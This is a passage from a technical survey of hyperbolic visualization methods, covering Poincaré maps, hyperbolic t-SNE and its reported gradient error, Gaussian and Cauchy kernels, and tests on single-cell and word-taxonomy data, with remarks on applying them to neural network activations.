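The next step turns the links into a similarity for every pair of items. Let A be the matrix of link weights and D the diagonal matrix that holds the total weight of each item's links. Their difference L = D − A is called the graph Laplacian, and the similarities are the entries of

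P = (I + L)⁻¹.

This matrix is the relative forest accessibility index. A spanning forest is a set of links without cycles that divides the items into one or more trees, each with a root. The entry pᵢⱼ is the probability that a random spanning forest, drawn with probability proportional to the product of its link weights, puts j in a tree rooted at i. Each row sums to 1.

Here are two of the rows for the animal tree from the earlier sections, with all seven nodes and every link of weight 1.

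| Item | Links from dog | Similarity to dog | Similarity to animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0.595 | 0.071 |
| mammal | 1 | 0.190 | 0.143 |
| cat | 2 | 0.095 | 0.071 |
| animal | 2 | 0.071 | 0.429 |
| bird | 3 | 0.024 | 0.143 |
| eagle, owl | 4 | 0.012 each | 0.071 each |

Klimovskaia and colleagues argue that this index is better than shortest paths because it raises the similarity between items that lie on many shortest paths, and such items are probably near the root. In this small tree, the index has the opposite effect on individual pairs. Dog is more similar to cat than to animal, although both are two links away and only animal lies on the paths between the two branches. The row for animal, the root, is spread fairly evenly over the whole tree, whereas the row for a leaf such as dog is concentrated on that leaf and its closest relatives.

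### Matching the similarities in the disk

Each item i also gets a position yᵢ in the disk. The algorithm converts the hyperbolic distances d between these positions into a second set of similarities,

qᵢⱼ = exp(−d(yᵢ,yⱼ)/γ) / Σₖ exp(−d(yᵢ,yₖ)/γ),

and moves the points to bring q close to p. If the match were exact, the difference between two distances from i would be

d(yᵢ,yₖ) − d(yᵢ,yⱼ) = γ ln(pᵢⱼ/pᵢₖ).

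Eagle, for instance, should be γ ln 16, or 2.77γ, further from dog than mammal is, while in the tree it is three links further. The parameter γ, usually 1 or 2, therefore sets the scale of the picture. A larger γ pushes the points outwards, and a very small one would keep them all near the centre, where the disk is almost flat. γ thus has much the same role as the curvature κ in hydra.

The loss is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ. Summed over all pairs, it equals

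Σᵢ Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

The first factor makes the loss much more sensitive to close pairs than to remote ones. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.01, the pair adds 0.21 to the loss. If p is 0.00001 and q is 0.000001, q is again ten times too small, which corresponds to the same error in distance, but the pair adds only 0.00002. Once branches are far enough apart, errors in the distances between them therefore have little effect on the optimization.

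To minimize the loss, the algorithm uses Riemannian stochastic gradient descent, which updates one batch of points at a time with the exponential map or a close approximation to it:

yᵢ ← exp_{yᵢ}(−η grad).

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Klimovskaia and colleagues needed fewer than 2,000 passes through each dataset. They report that different random starts made no significant difference to the pictures, although the loss can have several local minima.

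A graph with a known structure makes it possible to test these last steps on their own. *A Unified Framework of Hyperbolic Graph Representation Learning Methods* (2026) applies several methods to a balanced binary tree with 31 nodes. Poincaré maps, hydra, hydra+ and D-Mercator all closely reproduce the tree's organization, and hydra is by far the fastest of the four.

### Choosing the root

Klimovskaia and colleagues expect items with short distances to most others to end up near the centre of the disk. The loss cannot produce this because it depends only on distances, so any such tendency must come from where the optimizer starts and how it updates the points. Klimovskaia and colleagues also warn that the item nearest the centre need not be the root. If the user knows a root cell, the algorithm moves it to the centre with an isometry.

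The choice of root affects two results. The first is pseudotime, an estimate of how far a cell has developed, which in a Poincaré map is the hyperbolic distance from the root. If the disk reproduced the animal tree exactly, all four leaves would have pseudotime 2 with "animal" as the root. With "dog" as the root, the values would be 0 for dog, 2 for cat and 4 for eagle and owl. The second result is the division into lineages, because the algorithm groups cells by their angle around the root.

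### Tests on simulated and real cells

Klimovskaia and colleagues tested the method on three datasets simulated from known dynamical systems and on several datasets of real cells. One of the real datasets follows the formation of blood cells in mice. *CO-SNE* (2021) later reused it and describes it as 532 cells of nine types, with 382 coordinates each. The largest datasets were cell atlases of the flatworm *Planaria* and the roundworm *C. elegans*.

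The competing methods were PCA, t-SNE, UMAP, diffusion maps, PHATE, ForceAtlas2, Monocle 2, PAGA, SAUCIE and SIMLR. Most of them draw cells in flat space, and several are designed for studying cell development. The scores, Q_local and Q_global, range from 0 to 1 and measure how well a picture preserves near and far relations. Because they compare rankings of distances, a method can score well even if the distances themselves are wrong.

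On datasets with simple branching, such as a simulated switch between two states, PCA and SAUCIE also scored well. On the two worm atlases, which have many cell types and branches, their scores fell sharply, and Poincaré maps did significantly better than every other method. On a set of mouse blood progenitors, only Poincaré maps and t-SNE separated a small group of lymphoid cells, but t-SNE lost the arrangement of the groups relative to one another. For ordering cells in time, Klimovskaia and colleagues describe their results as comparable with those of diffusion pseudotime, the existing method they tested.

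The scores have two weaknesses as evidence for hyperbolic geometry. First, they use shortest paths in a nearest-neighbour graph as the true distances, which favours a method that starts from such a graph. Second, none of the ten competitors is the same algorithm with flat distances in its last step, so some of the advantage may come from the forest index or the loss rather than from curvature.

### A root in early blood development

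The most detailed case study reanalyses data on cells from mouse embryos between day 7 and day 8.25. Victoria Moignard and colleagues had measured the activity of selected genes in these cells at several stages, starting with the primitive streak stage, named after an early structure of the embryo. In previous analyses, endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, split from erythroid cells, which become red blood cells, at the later head-fold stage.

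One of those analyses took its root from a cluster that mixed cells of different stages. Klimovskaia and colleagues rejected this root because it contradicted the order of the stages. By visual inspection, they instead chose the outermost primitive-streak cell outside that cluster, which was not at the centre of the disk. They did so partly because an outer cell makes it easier to separate lineages by angle.

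After recentring the map, they divided the cells into five lineages. All erythroid cells fell into one lineage, which contained no endothelial cells. In that lineage, the main blood-forming genes were already active at the primitive-streak stage, which suggested that the cells' fate could be set much earlier than others had thought. Pseudotime also matched the developmental stages better than the earlier ordering had.

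This improvement is hard to interpret because the comparison changed both the root and the method. Computing diffusion pseudotime from the new root would have shown how much the disk contributed. Taking the root from the earliest stage also builds in some agreement with the stages. The gene differences are weaker support than they seem, since the map that defined the lineages was made from gene measurements, so cells in different lineages will differ in gene activity. Klimovskaia and colleagues say that laboratory work should validate any hypothesis of this kind.

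In the *C. elegans* atlas, the root was picked at random from a group of germline cells that lay close to other cells from young embryos. Pseudotime followed embryo age quite well, except at the youngest ages. Embryo age is a useful check because it is not an input to the algorithm, although it was used to choose the group of germline cells.

### Contrastive Poincaré Maps

Using the full matrix P limits how large a dataset can be in practice. For the 40,000 cells that Klimovskaia and colleagues sampled from the *C. elegans* atlas, P has 1.6 billion entries and takes up 6.4 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. The run took two to three hours on one GPU.

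In *Contrastive Poincaré Maps for Single-Cell Data Analysis*, Bhasker, Chung and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier hyperbolic methods require too much computation and are not accurate enough. They say these methods sacrifice global structure to preserve local structure, which is consistent with the loss above neglecting distant pairs. Their replacement uses contrastive learning, which pulls together pairs of examples that should be similar and pushes other pairs apart. It is self-supervised, meaning the pairs come from the data rather than from human labels.

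A fuller account, *Uncovering Developmental Lineages from Single-cell Data with Contrastive Poincaré Maps*, reports results on synthetic trees with up to five generations and 34,000 individuals. Distortion fell from 126.3 with Poincaré maps to 1.9 with contrastive Poincaré maps, which needed 13 times less memory. The new method also embedded 116,312 cells from mouse embryos, and case studies on mouse blood and the developing chicken heart tested whether it recovered known lineages.

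If the distortion figures hold, the good result on the 31-node tree does not extend to large trees. Comments posted with the preprint give some reason for caution. One commenter could not find a 99 per cent change between the two methods in the figure comparing them. Another disputes the preprint's claim that competing methods fail at around 100,000 cells, noting that people routinely run UMAP and t-SNE on datasets of that size.

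### scPhere and scDHMap

Poincaré maps assign a position to each cell directly and have no rule for placing a new one. Two related methods train an autoencoder, in which one neural network, the encoder, compresses each cell's measurements to a few coordinates and another, the decoder, reconstructs the measurements from them. The encoder can then place cells that were not in the training data.

Ding and Regev (2021) present scPhere in *Deep generative model embedding of single-cell RNA-Seq profiles*. It compresses each cell's gene counts into coordinates on a sphere or in hyperbolic space. The hyperbolic version uses the hyperboloid model for computation and the disk for display. The loss favours accurate reconstruction of the counts, using a statistical model suited to count data, and keeps the coordinates close to a bell-shaped distribution around the centre. The decoder also receives each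 cell's batch, such as the patient or laboratory it came from, so the coordinates need not encode batch differences.

This loss does not require distances between cells in the picture to match those in the data. On atlases of 35,699 retinal cells and 599,926 human cells, scPhere preserved the arrangement of cell groups with accuracies of 74 and 92 per cent, against 53 and 83 for UMAP and 47 and 79 for t-SNE. However, Ding and Regev centred this comparison on the spherical version, so it provides little evidence about negative curvature.

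scDHMap, introduced in *Complex hierarchical structures in single-cell genomics data* (2023), adds the missing term. Its loss combines reconstruction with a t-SNE objective that uses hyperbolic distances in the picture. Its count model also allows for dropout, in which a gene is active but the measurement records zero. Training uses 512 cells at a time, so the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of cells.

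The paper tests scDHMap on simulated branching trees in which dropout hid more than half of the entries, and 87 per cent in the hardest setting. The reference similarities came from the true, noise-free counts. scDHMap had the best Q_global, while Poincaré maps and scvis, a flat autoencoder with a t-SNE term, came close to it on Q_local. Poincaré maps beat t-SNE, UMAP and PHATE in every setting. scPhere did poorly throughout, so a hyperbolic space is not enough if the loss ignores distances. scDHMap had an advantage, though, because it received the gene counts as well as the 50 principal components that most of the other methods used.

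With three branches and about 75 per cent dropout, Poincaré maps produced a chaotic picture, and scDHMap's pseudotime correlated significantly better with the true order. In a simulation with six batches, uncorrected differences between batches made the Poincaré map meaningless. Both failures begin with the neighbour graph. If noise or batch determines which cells are neighbours, the graph is wrong and the later steps reproduce its errors.

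### What the method would assume about activations

Poincaré maps appear to be untested on neural network activations. The closest published application to a new kind of data is *Poincaré maps for visualization of large protein families*, which uses them to display relationships between protein sequences. Klimovskaia and colleagues say that the method can be applied to any data with a measure of similarity. Activations meet that condition, but each step of the method would need its own justification.

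The preliminary PCA matters most for the claim that hyperbolic tools show hierarchy that PCA misses. The standard recipe would reduce activations to 50 or 100 principal components before building the neighbour graph. A Poincaré map could then reveal hierarchy that a two-component PCA plot does not show, but any hierarchy in the discarded components would already be lost.

The method relies on close activations being related in the way that interests the researcher. A token's position in the prompt, or the wording of a template, could determine the neighbours much as batches did in the simulated cells. The usual values of σ also make sense only after rescaling. At σ = 1, a link of length 10 has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²². If all links were that long, P would be practically the identity matrix, and the similarities would contain no usable structure.

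Paths through the graph also mean less for activations than for cells. Cells develop continuously, and a large sample includes many stages between immature and mature, so a chain of neighbours can follow a real process. If a researcher collects one activation for "mammal" and one for "dog", there may be nothing between them. The algorithm would still connect the graph, and a forced link between two word groups would look like any other branch in the drawing.

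The root is the hardest part to transfer. A biologist can choose it from the youngest embryos and still use embryo age to check the resulting order. For words from a taxonomy, the root could be the activation of a general term such as "animal". Human knowledge of the taxonomy would then fix one end of the hierarchy, although the order of the other words could still differ from the taxonomy. Arbitrary tokens in running text have no obvious root, so distance from the centre would not clearly represent depth.

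## Hyperbolic t-SNE: its objective, its gradient error and the crowded rim

Poincaré maps are a loose adaptation of t-SNE, a popular nonlinear method for drawing high-dimensional data. Hyperbolic t-SNE stays closer to the original, but two published versions use an incorrect gradient formula to move the points. Correcting the formula lowers the loss but also pushes the points harder towards the rim of the disk, where a viewer can't tell them apart.

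### Ordinary t-SNE

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It first computes how similar each item j is to item i,

p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ−xⱼ|²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ−xₖ|²/2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all items except i. With n items, each pair then gets the similarity pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j))/2n, and these values add up to 1.

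The width σᵢ differs from item to item. The user chooses a perplexity, usually between 5 and 50, and the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that gives each item that perplexity. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the entropy, in bits, of the similarities p(j|i). It acts as an effective number of neighbours, so an item with 30 equally similar neighbours and no others has a perplexity of 30. Doubling the length of every activation doubles every σᵢ and leaves the similarities unchanged, so t-SNE doesn't need the rescaling that Poincaré maps would need.

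In the animal tree, each of the four leaves is at distance 2 from its sibling and 4 from the other two leaves. With a perplexity of 2, the search gives σᵢ ≈ 1.77 for every leaf. Dog then has a similarity of 0.77 to cat and 0.11 each to eagle and owl, so siblings are 6.8 times as similar as other pairs.

In the picture, item i has the position yᵢ, and t-SNE measures similarity with a different function:

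qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ−yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + |yₖ−yₗ|²)⁻¹.

The function 1/(1+d²) is the Student-t kernel, the "t" in t-SNE. An older method, SNE, used a Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²), in the picture. This produced cluttered pictures, because a point in many dimensions can have more neighbours at a moderate distance than a plane has room for. The t kernel spreads the points out because it falls much more slowly with distance. SNE's kernel falls to one thousandth of its maximum at a distance of 2.6, and the t kernel does so at 31.6.

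The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, C = Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ), which is zero only if the two sets of similarities agree. Its gradient is

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(1 + |yᵢ−yⱼ|²)⁻¹ (yᵢ − yⱼ).

Each pair of points acts as if joined by a spring, which pulls them together if they are less similar in the picture than in the data and pushes them apart if they are more similar. Implementations usually multiply all the pᵢⱼ by a constant for the first few hundred steps. This phase, called early exaggeration, strengthens the pull and helps clusters form.

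As with Poincaré maps, the loss hardly depends on how far apart distant items are. The upper levels of a tree are relations between distant groups, so t-SNE determines them only loosely, through chains of neighbours and the starting positions.

### Hyperbolic distances in the picture

Skrodzki, van Geffen and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating hyperbolic t-SNE*, adapt the method as directly as possible. They keep the pᵢⱼ and replace the straight-line distance between yᵢ and yⱼ with the hyperbolic distance dᵢⱼ in the Poincaré disk:

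qᵢⱼ = (1 + dᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + dₖₗ²)⁻¹.

The loss has the same form as before. A correct update rescales the gradient by the inverse metric and then follows a geodesic:

yᵢ ← exp_{yᵢ}(−η · (1−|yᵢ|²)²/4 · ∂C/∂yᵢ),

where η is the learning rate.

This objective can reach zero without reproducing the distances between the four leaves. Suppose dog and cat share one position, and eagle and owl share another at distance 2.41. Siblings then have a kernel value of 1, and other pairs have a value of 1/(1 + 2.41²), or about 1/6.8. All the similarities match and the loss is zero, but the picture is only two dots. The same solution works in the flat plane, so the hyperbolic version has no advantage here, and neither picture distinguishes dog from cat.

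Yuansheng Zhou and Tatyana Sharpee tried to preserve more of the long distances with h-SNE, which they published in 2021 for gene-expression data. As Skrodzki and colleagues describe it, the loss is C + λĈ, where C is the ordinary t-SNE loss and λ sets the weight of a second divergence Ĉ. The second term compares similarities that grow with distance:

p̂ᵢⱼ = (1 + |xᵢ−xⱼ|²) / Σₖₗ (1 + |xₖ−xₗ|²).

For the leaves, this value is 3.4 times as large for dog and eagle as for dog and cat, so distant pairs now have more influence. The corresponding values in the picture use hyperbolic distance, while C still uses flat distance for the same points. Xia therefore finds it unclear how an h-SNE picture relates to a truly hyperbolic one. The method also has no shortcut for large datasets and performs well only up to about 6,000 points.

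### The polar quadtree

All these methods are slow because each step of gradient descent needs the distances between all pairs of points. Ordinary t-SNE is often sped up with the Barnes–Hut scheme, which comes from simulations of gravity. The scheme divides the plane into four squares and keeps dividing each square until it holds at most one point. When it computes the forces on a point, it treats the points in a small, distant square as a single heavy point at their average position.

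Squares don't divide neatly in hyperbolic space, so Skrodzki and colleagues use a polar quadtree, which other researchers had designed for generating random hyperbolic graphs. It starts with a ring that contains all the points, cuts it by angle and by radius into four cells, then cuts those in the same way. They treat a cell as a single point if its largest internal distance, divided by its distance from the point in question, is below a threshold θ, usually 0.5. For the cell's average position they use the Einstein midpoint, which has a simple formula. It is about 7 per cent worse than the Fréchet mean on the Fréchet mean's own criterion, but the program can update it each time it adds a point to the cell.

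The original quadtree cut cells into parts of equal hyperbolic area. Skrodzki and colleagues instead cut them halfway along the drawn radius, which reduced the time per step by 11 to 64 per cent, depending on the dataset. *Accelerating t-SNE for hyperbolic embeddings*, an earlier master's thesis by one of the colleagues, van Geffen (2022), suggests a reason. Cells of equal area tend to be long and thin, so few are small enough in every direction to be treated as a single point. Cutting halfway along the radius allowed more grouping, even on artificial points placed to suit the equal-area tree.

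The tests covered human tissue samples (Lukk), simulated blood cells (Myeloid), the two worm atlases from the previous section, WordNet, and images of handwritten digits (MNIST). The error in the table is the share of points whose nearest neighbour in the picture has a different class label.

| Dataset | Points | Seconds per step, exact | Seconds per step, quadtree | Error, exact | Error, quadtree |
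|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukk | 5,372 | 1.20 | 0.17 | 4.13% | 4.11% |
| Myeloid | 8,000 | 2.57 | 0.30 | 20.46% | 21.39% |
| Planaria | 21,612 | 19.3 | 1.62 | 15.89% | 16.12% |
| MNIST | 70,000 | 191 | 4.57 | 4.12% | 3.96% |
| WordNet | 82,115 | 273 | 4.84 | – | – |
| *C. elegans* | 89,701 | 316 | 6.31 | 29.40% | 26.07% |

The quadtree was 7 to 56 times faster, with the largest gains on the three largest datasets. It embedded the whole *C. elegans* atlas within 45 minutes on an ordinary processor. Poincaré maps had taken longer on a GPU to embed fewer than half the cells. The approximate gradient differed from the exact one by 0.1 to 0.3 per cent on average, and the final loss differed by at most a few parts per million.

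These scores show that the quadtree approximates the exact calculation well. Both versions used the same formula for the forces, so comparing them doesn't test whether the exact calculation was right. None of the data came from the activations of an ordinary network. The WordNet points were an 11-dimensional embedding that Skrodzki and colleagues had trained on the taxonomy's own links.

### The missing factor

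Xia's 2025 master's thesis reports that this formula lacks a factor equal to the hyperbolic distance. The correct gradient takes only a few lines to derive. Write w = 1/(1+d²) for the kernel and Z for the sum of w over all pairs, so that q = w/Z. Because the pᵢⱼ add up to 1, the loss is

C = constant − Σ pₖₗ ln wₖₗ + ln Z.

Now treat the squared distance rᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ² as the variable. The derivative of ln w with respect to r is −w, and the derivative of w is −w². Therefore

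∂C/∂rᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼwᵢⱼ − wᵢⱼ²/Z = (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(1 + dᵢⱼ²)⁻¹.

Moving yᵢ changes both rᵢⱼ and rⱼᵢ, which gives a factor of 2. By the chain rule, the derivative of d² is 2d times the derivative of d, which gives another 2 and a factor of d. The result is

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(1 + dᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ dᵢⱼ ∂dᵢⱼ/∂yᵢ.

Skrodzki and colleagues give the same expression without the dᵢⱼ before the last derivative. The appendix of van Geffen's thesis shows the slip, with the derivative of d² in the second-to-last line and the derivative of d in its place in the last line.

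Xia traces the mistake to the original t-SNE paper, whose derivation contains two errors that cancel. In flat space, the derivative of the distance |yᵢ−yⱼ| is (yᵢ−yⱼ)/|yᵢ−yⱼ|, a vector of length 1. The chain rule also contributes a factor of |yᵢ−yⱼ|, and the product is yᵢ−yⱼ, as in the standard formula. The original derivation omits this factor but gives the derivative as yᵢ−yⱼ, which is too long by the same factor. The final formula is therefore correct, and t-SNE programs have long used it successfully.

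The hyperbolic version does not contain the second error. Skrodzki and colleagues differentiate the hyperbolic distance correctly, and the gradient has a hyperbolic length of 1 because moving a short way directly away from another point increases the distance by the same amount. Without the second error to cancel the missing factor, the published force on each pair is 1/d times the correct one.

| Hyperbolic distance d | Published factor, 1/(1+d²) | Correct factor, d/(1+d²) | Published force relative to correct |
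|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.099 | 10 times too large |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 2 times too large |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | correct |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.192 | 5 times too small |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 10 times too small |

The force between any two points still has the right direction, but the sum of the forces on a point can have the wrong one. For example, if a point has a similar neighbour at distance 0.5 and a dissimilar point at distance 5, the neighbour's pull is twice what it should be and the dissimilar point's push is a fifth of what it should be, so the pull is ten times too strong relative to the push.

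The published formula is also not the exact gradient of any other loss that depends only on distances. For such a loss, changing distance a must affect the force along distance b exactly as much as changing b affects the force along a. In the published formula, the first effect is proportional to a and the second to b, so they are unequal unless a = b.

According to Xia, CO-SNE contains the same mistake, although its kernel is slightly different. The derivation for h-SNE includes the factor, but Skrodzki and colleagues leave it out when they restate that method. Klimovskaia and colleagues give no explicit gradient for Poincaré maps, so Xia draws no conclusion about that method.

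A master's thesis normally gets less outside review than a journal article, but readers can check this derivation by hand. Martin Skrodzki and Klaus Hildebrandt, who co-wrote the article, also supervised the thesis. Delft's repository entry for the article mentions no correction, but this is weak evidence either way because such entries often go unchanged.

### The missing inverse metric

Xia also found that the program accompanying the article omits the inverse metric, the factor (1−|y|²)²/4 in the update rule above. This makes steps too long everywhere, most of all near the rim. According to the thesis, the article describes the procedure correctly, but the factor given in the article is (1−|y|²)/2, the square root of the correct one.

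To measure the effect of both faults, Xia ran three versions on MNIST, the two worm atlases and WordNet, using 10,000 points from each and a perplexity of 30. The version with both faults had the highest loss on every dataset. Its run soon stalled because the program skips steps that would take points out of the disk, and its oversized steps would have done so. Restoring the inverse metric let the optimization continue, and correcting the gradient as well gave the lowest final loss.

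However, the corrected version's loss first rose, then stayed level, and only later fell below that of the other versions. Xia attributes the rise to early exaggeration and the level stretch to the new factor. All points start within 0.0001 of the centre, so no two are more than about 0.0004 apart, which initially makes the corrected forces at least 2,500 times weaker than the published ones. The faulty gradient could therefore still be ahead at the end of a short run. Skrodzki and colleagues allowed at most 1,000 steps, while Xia's runs with the t kernel took between 3,414 and 8,247.

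The error also changes how the pictures look. With the published formula, the pull between two similar points stays almost constant as they approach each other, instead of fading to zero as it should, so they can end up on top of one another. Xia's pictures from the faulty gradient seem to contain fewer points because of this overlap. The tightness of clusters in such a picture is partly a product of the error and is weak evidence about the data.

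### Why the points go to the rim

With the t kernel, the final pictures from both gradients had most of their points near the rim and little visible structure, except to some extent for *Planaria*. The intermediate pictures from the corrected gradient showed some structure, but it disappeared as the optimization continued.

Points crowd at the rim mainly because the t kernel needs long distances, and the visible part of the disk is too small to provide them. Two points at radius 0.999 on opposite sides of the centre are 15.2 apart in hyperbolic distance. Within that region, the t kernel can make the closest pair at most 1 + 15.2², or about 232, times as similar as the most distant pair. The Gaussian similarities of the inputs can differ by factors of millions, and fast implementations set the smallest ones to zero. For a pair whose input similarity p is zero, increasing the distance always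 reduces the loss.

Ordinary t-SNE has the same tendency, and its pictures often grow to several hundred units across. This is harmless in a flat plane because the viewer can zoom out. The disk already shows the whole hyperbolic plane, so larger distances only push points closer to the rim, where points that look identical can be far apart. Two points in the same direction at radii 0.999 and 0.99999999999 are 18.4 apart (Xia's thesis prints 16.1), which is farther than two points at radius 0.999 on opposite sides of the disk.

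Curvature also brings the directions of the repulsive forces closer together. If two points lie at radius 3 in directions at right angles, each pushes the other at 45 degrees to the outward direction in a flat plane, but at less than 6 degrees in the hyperbolic plane, where the tangent of the angle is 1/cosh 3. For a point far from the centre, the pushes from most other points therefore add up to a nearly straight outward force instead of partly cancelling.

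The missing factor had masked some of this crowding by keeping the points closer together. The published formula overstates forces at distances below 1 and understates them above 1, so it strengthens the pull between close neighbours and weakens the push between distant points. Correcting it multiplies the push by 5 at distance 5 and by 10 at distance 10.

Skrodzki and colleagues had already noticed that points moved to the rim quickly. They reduced the usual learning rate by a factor of 1,000 and stopped each run as soon as any point came within 0.0001 of the rim. A picture from a run stopped this way shows an intermediate stage of the optimization, when the loss could still have fallen. Anyone comparing two layers of a network with this method would need to check that both runs had reached a similar stage, because otherwise the pictures might differ only in how far the points had moved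 outwards.

An interactive viewer like Lamping's would make crowded neighbourhoods readable one at a time, but it can't show them all clearly in a single picture.

### A Gaussian kernel

Xia proposes going back to the Gaussian kernel of SNE and calls the result Hyperbolic SNE. The similarities in the picture become

qᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σ²) / Σₖₗ exp(−dₖₗ²/2σ²),

and the same derivation as before gives the gradient

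∂C/∂yᵢ = (2/σ²) Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) dᵢⱼ ∂dᵢⱼ/∂yᵢ.

Without the factor 1/(1+d²), the pull between similar points grows in proportion to their distance, while the push between dissimilar points fades quickly with distance because q does. Both effects keep the picture compact. The t kernel compensates for the lack of room in a flat plane, but hyperbolic space has plenty of room, so there is less reason to use the kernel here.

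The table compares three kernels. Its last column assumes two points at the given distance on opposite sides of the centre.

| Kernel | Distance at which it falls to 1/1,000 | Drawn distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Student-t, 1/(1+d²) | 31.6 | 0.9999997 |
| Exponential, exp(−d), as in Poincaré maps with γ = 1 | 6.9 | 0.939 |
| Gaussian, σ² = 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.393 |

Xia used σ² = 0.2 for all four datasets. The points stayed away from the rim, and the structures that the t kernel had shown only temporarily for *Planaria* and WordNet were still there at the end of the run. The layout depends strongly on σ², though. On MNIST, σ² = 0.01 left all the points clumped at the centre, and σ² = 5 sent them back to the rim.

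The reason is that σ, like γ in Poincaré maps, effectively sets the curvature. Measured in units of σ, the plane has curvature −σ², so a small σ gives a nearly flat picture. Even at σ² = 0.2, the two points in the last row of the table lie where a circle is only 12 per cent longer than a flat circle of the same radius. Avoiding the rim therefore gives up some of the extra room that was the reason for using hyperbolic space.

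The t kernel in Xia's tests has a fixed scale of 1, so replacing it with a Gaussian at σ² = 0.2 changes both the kernel's shape and the effective curvature. Dividing the distances in the t kernel by a constant would also move the points inwards. Without a test of that rescaling, it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the Gaussian shape.

### Trees and neighbours

Xia then tested the methods on artificial trees. Each node was a small cluster of points, and the centres of linked clusters were 5 apart by default. The algorithms received the path lengths between all points. Two trees had two children per node and depths of 5 and 6, one had three children per node and depth 6, and one had four children per node and depth 5. By the thesis's formula, they have 63, 127, 1,093 and 1,365 nodes respectively, although its captions give much larger numbers.

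Some of the branching was visible with ordinary t-SNE, mainly because Xia had coloured the nodes by depth and drawn the links, but the largest trees were cluttered. Both hyperbolic methods generally placed deeper nodes nearer the rim, though neither reproduced a tree perfectly. They did about equally well on the small trees. On the large ones, the t kernel pushed most nodes to the rim, while the Gaussian kernel spread the levels out more gradually.

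Xia judged these pictures by eye. The thesis reports neither the distortion nor the correlation between hyperbolic radius and depth, although the true distances were known. The growing density of points towards the rim is weak evidence by itself, because most of the disk's hyperbolic area lies there whatever the data. The colours are better evidence, because the algorithms were not given the depths. They show that the Gaussian version can display a tree when the input distances come from one.

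The numerical test used the four real datasets and measured how well each picture preserves neighbours. For every point, Xia took the 30 nearest neighbours in the data and the k nearest in the picture, for k from 1 to 30, and counted the points that appear in both sets. Precision is this count divided by k, and recall is the count divided by 30.

The corrected t kernel did better than the faulty one, but only slightly at larger k. The Gaussian kernel did worst on MNIST, *C. elegans* and WordNet, but came close to the corrected t kernel on *Planaria*. The gap between the Gaussian and the corrected t kernel was widest on MNIST, the one dataset without a clear hierarchy, and Xia suggests that the Gaussian may suit hierarchical data better. Four datasets are too few to establish this, and Xia calls for further research.

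The Gaussian kernel produced more readable pictures but usually preserved neighbours less accurately than the t kernel. Xia offers two explanations. The Gaussian packs points closely, so a small movement can change which ones are nearest. It also gives almost no similarity to many pairs that have some under the t kernel, which leaves their positions less constrained. Xia considers the measure of neighbour preservation too strict for methods that match similarities, because it counts exact neighbours.

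Another reason not to choose a kernel by this score alone is that neighbours in the picture are found by hyperbolic distance, as in the version by Skrodzki and colleagues that the thesis follows. Two points near the rim can be far apart in hyperbolic distance and still fall on the same pixel. The t kernel gets full credit for separating them, although viewers can't see the separation.

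## CO-SNE and UMAP for networks trained in hyperbolic space

Some networks produce features that lie in hyperbolic space, usually with dozens of dimensions, so plotting them requires reducing them to two. CO-SNE adapts t-SNE to this kind of input. UMAP, a general method for visualizing high-dimensional data, has an option to place points in the hyperbolic plane, and researchers have also used it on hyperbolic networks. The structure visible in these plots can come from the network's training loss or from the visualization method.

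### Similarities in CO-SNE

In *CO-SNE*, Yunhui Guo, Haoran Guo and Stella Yu introduce a method that changes how t-SNE computes similarity in both the input and the output. For the input, they keep t-SNE's Gaussian similarities but compute them from the hyperbolic distance d between features. This matters most near the rim of the Poincaré ball. Two features in the same direction at radii 0.99 and 0.999 are 2.3 apart in hyperbolic distance but only 0.009 apart in straight-line distance, so ordinary t-SNE would treat them as near duplicates.

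For the picture, CO-SNE replaces the Student-t kernel with a Cauchy kernel,

qᵢⱼ = (1 + d(yᵢ,yⱼ)²/γ²)⁻¹ / Σₖₗ (1 + d(yₖ,yₗ)²/γ²)⁻¹,

with γ = 0.1. At γ = 1 this is the t kernel, and any other γ amounts to dividing all distances by γ first. CO-SNE therefore uses the simple rescaling that was missing from Xia's comparison of kernels. CO-SNE's kernel falls to one thousandth of its maximum at a distance of 3.16, a tenth of the distance that the t kernel needs. Two points that far apart on opposite sides of the centre appear at 0.66 of the disk's radius, well inside the rim. As with Xia's Gaussian, the price is a flatter picture, here with an effective curvature of only −0.01.

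### Too little repulsion, or too much

Guo and colleagues chose a small γ because they found the t kernel too weak at pushing dissimilar points apart. They argue that hyperbolic distance grows so fast towards the rim that the t kernel loses its heavy tail and falls as quickly as a Gaussian. Xia found the opposite problem, that a t kernel pushes most points to the rim.

The table gives each kernel's value, scaled to a maximum of 1, for a point at the centre and another at the stated drawn distance.

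| Drawn distance | Hyperbolic distance d | Gaussian, exp(−d²/2) | t kernel, γ = 1 | Cauchy, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.0082 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 0.013 | 0.10 | 0.0012 |
| 0.99 | 5.29 | 0.0000008 | 0.034 | 0.0004 |

The tails may look alike because all three curves drop to zero at the rim when plotted against position in the disk. As a function of hyperbolic distance, however, the t kernel is the same as in flat space, so the usual definition doesn't support the claim that it has lost its heavy tail. The tail carries even more total weight in the hyperbolic plane because there is much more room far away. At distance 10, the kernel's value times the circumference of a circle of that radius is about 680, compared with 0.6 in a flat plane.

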